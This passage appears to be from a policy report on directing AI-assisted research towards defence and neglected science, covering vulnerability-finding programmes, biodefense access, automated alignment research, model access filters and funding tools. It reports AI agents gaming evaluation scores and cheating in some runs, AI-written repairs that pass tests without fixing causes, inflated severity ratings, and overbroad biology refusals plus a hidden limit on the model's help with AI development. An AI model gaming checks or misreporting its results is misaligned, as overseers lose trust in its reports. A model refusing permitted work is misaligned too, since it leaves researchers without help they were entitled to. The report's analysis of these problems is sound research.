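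Zhang and colleagues also had two simpler AI agents write repairs. Two people reviewed the repairs that had passed every automatic test and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some repairs prevented the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The finalists' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%. Even in software, then, automatic scoring can miss bad repairs, so people still have to review the code.

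After the final, DARPA offered another $1.4 million for work on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies trusted their own staff, and others wanted the help but couldn't get permission.

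Finalists had to agree to release their systems in order to accept prizes. This helps small organizations that can't afford commercial tools, but attackers can download the same systems and use only the part that finds flaws. The projects that received repairs are probably more secure now. A power company that hasn't adopted the tools may be worse off, because attackers can try them without waiting for approval.

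### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it considered the model too good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, calls this "differential access".

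The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. Epoch AI points out that spending on finding flaws had also jumped, so older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI products. Of the five reports they received from Mythos Preview, only one identified a genuine flaw, which was minor.

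The gain was much clearer in *exploiting* known flaws, which is what an attacker needs. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in this skill, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Part of this contrast comes from the tests, because only one of the about fifteen security benchmarks in Epoch AI's index explicitly measures defence. Better exploitation also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real, and Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models.

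Since then, finding flaws has raced ahead of fixing them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its own scans of open-source software:

| Stage | Number by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers repaired | 629 |

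Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so the flaws counted at one stage are not always a subset of those counted at the stage before. Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that human review is the bottleneck and that it has confirmed many flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 repairs, including just 15 since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this count is lower than 629 because it covers only entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck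 sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in the post that gives the 217 figure.

Anthropic's higher count of repairs also shows a growing backlog. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) puts that count at 421 in September, which means maintainers made 208 repairs in about two months. Claude found 11,813 more possible flaws in the same period, or about 57 for every repair.

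It is uncertain how many of those findings matter. Outside firms reviewed only about a sixth of them and confirmed 94.2% of that share, including flaws that somebody else had already reported. Claude also overstates severity. In September, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, went through 34 later reports and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

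Companies that repair their own code have done better than open-source volunteers. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. Funding maintainers might therefore have improved safety more than funding further scanning. In June, Anthropic said it would shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting the fixes installed.

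A released patch protects only those who install it, and it can show everyone else where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes an argument that AI agents can turn these clues into working attacks. Suppose a hospital needs 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to develop an attack from it. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28.

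VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was overstated. The number may equally be low because people repaired the flaws in time. Nobody outside the partner companies can see most of what they fixed, so the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether Glasswing put defenders ahead. It shows that attack and defence both advanced, and that defenders got the new model first.

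### Biological defence has fewer results to count

In May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted developers free use of its biology model, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI also offered federal agencies early access, according to Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026). OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists the work the company wants to support, including watching for outbreaks, modelling how they spread, protective measures other than drugs, and medical countermeasures.

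No public measurement yet shows that the programme has helped detect an outbreak earlier or sped up the development of a vaccine. Six months is a short time, and free access to a model doesn't pay for slow steps such as testing and manufacturing a vaccine. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted in April that no fully AI-designed drug had passed a final-stage trial.

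Outbreak detection could produce evidence much sooner. OpenAI's partners could take records from past outbreaks, hide everything after a set date, and compare how many days analysts need to detect each outbreak with and without the model. Detection also gives attackers little help, whereas research on countermeasures can overlap with knowledge of the diseases themselves. It isn't yet possible to say whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

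### AI systems working on alignment

Two Anthropic projects in 2026 have clearer results because the researchers chose problems where solutions could be scored. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

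The score was the share of a performance gap that the training closed. Suppose the weak model judges 60% of cases correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on perfectly labelled examples. A method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5. Two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting known methods. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, about seven times what two people would work in seven eight-hour days.

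The agents also found ways to score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could ignore the weak model. The best method worked on new mathematics and coding data, but a second method failed on code. When the team tried an idea from the project on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The Decoder reported that the results had "vanished in production", which is a little unfair because the team tested a different idea from the best method, one that had scored 0.78, and tried only one simple way of applying it.

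When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few. Giving each agent a different starting point kept them apart and led to higher scores. This is relevant to the streetlight effect because a company that runs many copies of one model can apparently prevent this convergence with little effort.

The second project, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Agents proposed training methods, tested them on public benchmarks and tried again. Depending on the behaviour, their best methods closed from 26% (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. The gains carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen and to larger models.

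The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison was uneven. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw a score. The agents tried 44 to 221 methods on each problem and saw a score for every one. Their low cost is more impressive than their win. At about $4 an hour each, running five agents for 48 hours cost $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

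Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance, and excluded those runs. Any cheating their monitors missed would still be in the results, though the unseen benchmarks make it unlikely that such cheating explains much of the gain.

Both teams say they favoured problems that are easy to score. Wen and colleagues write that most alignment research can't be graded by its outcome. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten problems with harder ones, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where a person's misjudgement could let an agent's errors through. The preference for easily scored work that favours mathematics over nutrition therefore also operates within a single defensive field. Wen and colleagues hope that handing the gradable problems to agents will free people for the vaguer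 ones. That could happen, but a laboratory might also hire fewer people for the vaguer work once agents are steadily producing good scores.

These methods may improve capability as well as safety. Developers also make chatbots more helpful by having them learn from imperfect judgements, so a better way of doing this would improve the product. The August project is more clearly defensive because it targeted specific failures and rejected methods that made the model less capable, but did not reward methods for making it more capable.

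### Who may use the model, and for what

Access rules are meant to help defenders without helping attackers, but they also determine which scientists can use the best models. In June 2026 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked", and it sent those requests to a less capable model. A nutritionist asking about muscle loss might therefore have got an answer from the weaker model, while a layout theorist could use Fable 5 at full strength.

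Anthropic replies that it expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocking biology also let it release the model to everyone else. Biologists were no worse off than if the model had not been released, but much worse off than if it had been released with accurate filters.

Accurate filters are hard to build because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 biology requests are malicious, and a filter stops nine of them but also blocks 3% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks about 3,000 legitimate requests, or about 333 for every malicious one it stops. Someone who thinks one successful attack could kill thousands of people will accept that ratio, but a biologist who sees only the blocked requests will think the filter is broken.

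Few tests have measured how often AI models block harmless requests. In SecureBio's tests, most models seldom refused acceptable biology questions, though Claude Opus 5.5 often did. Even a low refusal rate can disrupt an agent's work. If a filter passes 97% of harmless requests and a project needs 20 of them, the chance that all 20 get through is only 54%, assuming each is blocked independently. SecureBio's tests count blocked questions, but nobody seems to have measured how many weeks the blocks delay research, which would depend on how good the substitute model is.

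When safeguards obstruct legitimate research, AI companies usually vet users and relax the restrictions for those they approve. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers less restricted service to selected institutions that have contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another tier, in which organizations explain who they are and what they plan to do. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI also asks for strong security and governance. A drug company with a compliance department can meet these conditions much more easily than a four-person nutrition research group, so vetting probably shifts research towards large institutions as well as towards safe uses. Anthropic has a similar scheme for security professionals, which lifts some of the safeguards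 that would block their work.

Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced language models, and at first the limit was hidden from users. Anthropic defended it as a way to avoid speeding up developers who break its terms, but agreed to make it visible after complaints. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). A hidden limit is worse for a scientist than a refusal, because it can spoil an experiment without anyone noticing. Alignment researchers outside the company were especially likely to be affected, since they train and test language models in much the same way as the developers Anthropic wanted to slow down.

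## Evidence on tools for redirecting research

Funders tried to redirect scientists long before AI could do research, and economists have estimated what some of those attempts cost and achieved. Most of the estimates come from medicine, but AI funders can use them to judge roughly what a change of direction might cost and how it could go wrong.

### The price of moving a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets biomedical scientists propose their own projects. It also publishes requests for applications, which reserve money for topics the agency wants studied. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these requests to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on.

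Myers examined about 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a request. A program scored how closely each request resembled the scientist's earlier publications, giving more weight to rare shared terms. Myers then estimated how this similarity and the money on offer affected the scientist's chance of applying, allowing for the expected number of rivals.

Similarity mattered far more than money, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder would have to offer about four times as much money to move a scientist by one standard deviation in similarity.

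One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away. Even a move this small can require new knowledge, and a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000.

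The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. If quadrupling a grant adds $1 million, the original grant was about $333,000 a year. Suppose a health agency wants 20 laboratories to switch from studying diet and bone density to studying diet and falls, a move of one standard deviation for each. Ordinary grants for all 20 would cost $26.7 million over four years. Grants large enough to make them switch would cost $106.7 million, or $80 million more.

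The laboratories would spend much of the extra $80 million on research, so it would not all be wasted. The figure is also uncertain. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) summarizes an early draft of the same study and gives a premium of only 65%, which would reduce the extra cost to about $17 million.

In practice, the NIH's targeted awards were about 9% larger in their first year than open ones, or 22% larger when Myers compared awards won by the same scientist, which is far less than four times as large. The requests probably attracted mostly scientists already close to the topic. This keeps the price down, but it also means a request that draws many applicants may redirect hardly any of them.

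Targeted funding does not seem to produce worse science. In one of the most thorough comparisons, winning either a directed or an undirected grant raised a measure of publication impact by about 7%. The 2018 draft concluded that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. The published version is more favourable to directed research, concluding that more productive applicants may more than make up for the extra cost. However, the change of direction may not last, as Dinerstein reports that many scientists returned to their main interests when the grant ended.

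### Research goes where results come sooner

Funders can also redirect research by making success measurable sooner. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this for cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (2013). Trials of these drugs usually have to show that patients live longer, so they can finish quickly for deadly cancers but take many years for cancers that most patients survive. A trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread took three years, while one in men whose cancer had not spread took 18.

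Companies usually file for a patent on a drug long before they can sell it. If a company files at the start of a three-year trial, it has 17 years of a 20-year patent left when the trial ends, but only two if the trial takes 18 years. Managers who care too much about short-term profit would also avoid the longer trial.

Budish and colleagues matched records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival.

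| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

Across types and stages of cancer, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. Treatments for early cancers might be harder to improve on, or demand for new ones might be lower, so this correlation alone doesn't show that delay discourages research.

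Blood cancers provide a better test. Regulators accept early measures such as blood cell counts, called *surrogate endpoints*, as evidence that a leukaemia drug works, so companies don't have to wait for survival results. Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about 2.1 times as many trials as other cancers. Blood cancers may differ in other ways, such as how easily doctors can take samples, but the lack of the pattern among them is good evidence that waiting time matters.

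Delay reduced privately funded research more than publicly funded research, although about half of the trials had no recorded sponsor. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of delays.

AI benchmarks play a similar role to surrogate endpoints, since developers get a score long before anyone knows whether a model has helped to cure a disease. The cancer evidence suggests that a good early measure could attract a lot of work to a neglected field. Such a measure could also shorten studies. With AI doing the desk work, the frailty study would take 36.5 months. If grip strength after six weeks reliably predicted falls, follow-up would drop from two years to six weeks and the study would take 14 months.

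A bad surrogate measure would attract as much research as a good one. For example, prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein, tends to rise as prostate cancer grows but doesn't cause the growth, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. A funder who wants a benchmark for frailty nutrition should therefore first pay for trials that compare early measures with later falls.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

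Companies have little reason to develop vaccines for people who can't afford them. In an *advance market commitment*, donors promise to subsidize a product that meets set standards, and the company agrees to keep the price low. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation made a $1.5 billion commitment of this kind for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

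Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, describe its rules in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Companies could charge poor countries at most $3.50 a dose. A company that promised to supply 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as an extra payment on its first sales. This rule was meant to encourage companies to build factories. If a single company could collect the whole fund at a fixed subsidy per dose, extra factories would only bring it the same money sooner.

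By 2020, more than 150 million children had received a pneumococcal vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. However, some of these children would have been vaccinated anyway, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual". As a partial substitute, they use the rotavirus vaccine, which the same organization bought for poor countries without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in those countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If it had grown at the rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunized and more than 12 million healthy years of life would have been lost.

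If the commitment caused the whole difference, donors paid about $125 of the $1.5 billion for each healthy year, not counting the ordinary price of the vaccines. But this estimate relies on a comparison with only one other vaccine, and governments may have wanted the pneumococcal vaccine more. *Unjournal Evals*, a public assessment of the paper, suggests further checks on the estimates.

The evidence that the commitment led to new research is weaker. Vaccines suited to poor countries were already in late-stage trials in 2007. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, conclude that the commitment had little effect on vaccine research but sped up the supply of vaccines. Only one new vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, appeared while the commitment was running, and donors had also funded that company's research directly.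 Nagar and colleagues think the American government's advance orders for Covid-19 vaccines probably sped up research, though demand was already very high and the vaccines built on earlier publicly funded science.

Critics also object to the price. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières called for a critical review of the scheme in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), because COVAX, which bought Covid-19 vaccines for many countries, drew heavily on it. Some activists argued that $3.50 was more than a dose cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that companies may refuse even a price above their manufacturing costs, for instance because richer countries might then demand the same price. They calculate that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the lower price had only a 4% chance of driving the companies away. But both original suppliers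 stayed when the price fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that at least one would probably have accepted a lower price at the start.

Kremer and colleagues think a commitment aimed at a more distant technology could do more good, but political incentives favour products that are nearly ready. Companies with such products have more reason to lobby, and politicians want results before they leave office.

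### The same tools for automated research

A funder can use similar tools to steer AI, though some of the people who respond will be AI developers instead of laboratory heads.

| Tool | Who can use it | How soon it acts | How people could game it | Closest AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted grants | Governments and charities | Months to choose projects, years for results | Describe existing work in the new terms | The Genesis Mission, which chose its first projects in July 2026 |
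| Prizes and purchase commitments | Anyone whose promise to pay is believable | Two years or more | Meet the specification without solving the problem | The AI Cyber Challenge |
| Datasets | Funders, hospitals and research institutes | Months if records exist, decades if they don't | Submit large amounts of cheap, repetitive data | The protein archive behind AlphaFold |
| Benchmarks and training tasks | Groups of experts, if developers agree to use their work | Weeks to months after release | Train on the answers or exploit the grader | Science benchmarks and companies that sell training tasks |
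| Reserved computing time | AI companies, cloud providers and governments | Days | Use it for other work | Nvidia's support for the DNA model Evo2 |

These examples show that people can use the tools with AI, but not how much research each tool redirected. For example, developers were already improving at computer security when DARPA offered its prizes.

Funders could use Myers's method to test whether a targeted programme changes what scientists study. The Department of Energy could score how closely each winning Genesis project resembles its team's earlier work, and do the same for projects it funded through open competitions. If the Genesis teams had moved no further from their earlier work than the other teams, the programme might be speeding up existing fields, but it wouldn't be changing their direction.

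The choice of topics can also be political. Myers reports that members of Congress ask the NIH for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patient groups. NIH staff also use the resulting requests for applications to fill gaps in the agency's funding, so the final wording can be broader than what Congress wanted. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a request that covered many other dangerous microbes. AI funders could similarly combine a popular disease with neglected ones that need the same data.

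Prizes and purchase commitments let the funder name a problem without choosing the method. A foundation could promise to buy a treatment for sleeping sickness, and a company could look for one with a specialized model, a chatbot or no AI at all. This is safer for the foundation than a prize for the best AI model, because it pays only if the treatment works. But the company would have to pay for years of research first, which small teams can't afford. Kremer and colleagues write that commitments are meant to supplement rather than replace direct research funding.

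The vaccine scheme also required poor countries to pay part of the price. For a technology still far from use, this requirement tests whether people want the product, since a product can meet every technical standard and still be useless to a clinic. A funder of AI tools for rural clinics could require a small payment from health ministries before releasing the full subsidy. But if the payment is too high, patients will go without a tool that works.

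Commitments may suit AI better than their record in research suggests. The strongest evidence for the vaccine scheme concerns factories and adoption, slow steps that matter more as AI makes vaccine candidates cheaper to design. In computer security, DARPA paid its finalists for finding flaws, but a funder worried about the backlog of repairs could instead pay when hospitals install a fix.

### Datasets for neglected problems

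IFP proposes that governments pay for the ingredients of what it calls natural law models. These are specialized AI systems that learn from experiments or physical simulations, as AlphaFold did, instead of mainly from text. The ingredients are large, consistent datasets, computing power, and people who understand both AI and the science.

IFP suggests different remedies depending on what is missing. If the data exist but are scattered, a funder should pay for common standards and an archive. If scientists know how to run the experiments but haven't done enough of them, automated laboratories could help. If nobody can yet measure the right thing, the money should go to new instruments. Research on nutrition for frailty needs common standards and an archive for its old trials, but an automated laboratory can't produce new trials.

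Several public programmes are already producing data that could support research on many diseases. The NIH's Bridge2AI is assembling biomedical datasets, and the British government's OpenBind is measuring how small molecules attach to proteins. A charity concerned about sleeping sickness could offer to pay OpenBind to measure proteins from the parasite that causes it. This would probably cost much less than starting a new project.

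Datasets can also help people far outside the field that produced them. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GenCast on a public European record of past weather. IFP reports that organizations use such models to prepare for disasters and help farmers decide when to plant. These forecasts could protect health in poor countries without a programme for any particular disease.

General-purpose models may overtake specialized ones, but IFP points out that they will need the same data. Channing and Ghosh add that most models are soon replaced, while a good dataset can stay useful for decades. This is a strong argument for funding data before models. They also observe that universities undervalue data work when they hire and promote scientists, so a grant for a dataset may need to include permanent jobs for the people who maintain it.

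Flaws in a dataset can last as long as people use it. The weather record used for GenCast combines measurements with a physics simulation, and IFP warns that this process can produce weather that breaks physical laws. A model trained on the record could learn these errors. Funders should pay people to look for mistakes as well as to add data, especially if they pay contributors by volume.

### Benchmarks for health and animal welfare

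A benchmark is cheaper than a large dataset and can influence developers within months, but its scoring has to reward useful predictions. Suppose 5% of older people in a study will break a bone in a fall. A model that predicts "no fracture" for everyone is right 95% of the time but catches none of the fractures. Channing and Ghosh describe a more general version of this problem, in which ordinary training improves average performance but misses rare events. They recommend shared benchmarks for such problems because the same solution could help researchers who study extreme weather and protein folding. A test of fracture prediction should count how many fractures a model catches at a fixed number of false alarms.

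For sleeping sickness, a foundation could have laboratories test 10,000 compounds against the parasite and keep the results for 2,000 of them secret. Developers would then predict which of those 2,000 kill the parasite without harming human cells. If the foundation chose the 2,000 at random, many would closely resemble compounds with published results, and a model could score well by copying the nearest known result. The foundation could prevent this by withholding the results for whole chemical families.

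Developers would still need a reason to compete, since people with sleeping sickness can't pay much for drugs. A prize would attract some teams. The foundation could also turn the published results into training tasks and give them to developers for free. Developers would then not have to buy the tasks, though they would still have to pay for the computing to train on them. Channing and Ghosh cite the case of BenevolentAI, which used AI to identify an existing drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for Covid-19. American regulators authorized that use within a year. Baricitinib already had a manufacturer and safety data, which a new drug for sleeping sickness would lack.

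Animal welfare is harder to score because animals can't report how they feel. An organizer could start with an injury vets can check, such as broken breastbones, which are common in laying hens. Vets would examine several thousand birds, and models would have to identify the injured ones from video. The test would have to use farms absent from the training data, because a model might otherwise learn to recognize a badly run barn by its lighting instead of detecting injuries.

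A good score could still lead to bad decisions. Hens that can fly sometimes break bones by crashing into perches, so a farm rewarded only for fewer fractures might keep its birds in cages. This is the multitask problem again, with injuries measured and freedom of movement neglected. A better benchmark would include signs of normal behaviour, such as foraging and dust bathing. Its organizers would have to decide how much each sign counts, and they should publish their reasons because the decision depends on values as well as biology.

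### Moving computing power between fields

A processor can simulate air currents in the morning and proteins in the afternoon. Switching it to a new field doesn't put a career at risk or require a new laboratory, so it avoids most of the costs that Myers measured. An AI company could reserve 5% of its research computing for neglected diseases tomorrow, and it would mainly give up whatever else it had planned to do with that computing.

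Nvidia gave the developers of Evo2 access to 2,000 advanced chips. IFP estimates that Evo2's final training run would have cost about $10 million, and that training GenCast probably cost closer to $10,000. The extra $80 million for moving 20 laboratories would therefore pay for about eight training runs like Evo2's or 8,000 like GenCast's.

That comparison is too favorable to computing, because a training run is only one part of a project, whereas a laboratory does the whole project. Suppose a nutrition group wants a model the size of GenCast to predict the results of diet trials. Harmonizing the data from sixty old trials might take about 2,200 hours at the pace of the cancer imaging project. At $75 an hour, that would cost $165,000, more than sixteen times the cost of the computing. A free month on a supercomputer would hardly help the group until someone had harmonized the data.

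The developers would also have to understand nutrition. IFP notes that the teams behind successful models included experts in the relevant science, who could spot errors in the data and design the model to suit the problem. Moving computing power to another field therefore still requires moving some people, though a few specialists may be able to direct a lot of computing. IFP recommends placing AI engineers in scientific laboratories, which lets scientists stay in their own field.

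AI agents might also make it easier for scientists to change topics. A bone specialist could ask an agent to summarize research on falls and write unfamiliar statistical code, which would reduce the need for new knowledge but not for new equipment. Myers's study uses NIH data from before modern AI, so economists could repeat it with recent requests and see whether scientists who use AI apply for topics further from their earlier work. If they do, a targeted grant now produces a larger change of direction than Myers's figures suggest.

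Nobody knows how much computing specialized scientific models need, and IFP wants funders to survey researchers before buying more. That need will differ by field. In materials science, AI can already propose more compounds than chemists can make, and making a single new material can take years. Cell biologists lack instruments that can follow many molecules in a living cell over time. Data on large earthquakes are scarce because such earthquakes are rare. Extra computing would do little about any of these shortages. Funders could help the chemists and cell biologists by paying for furnaces and microscopes.
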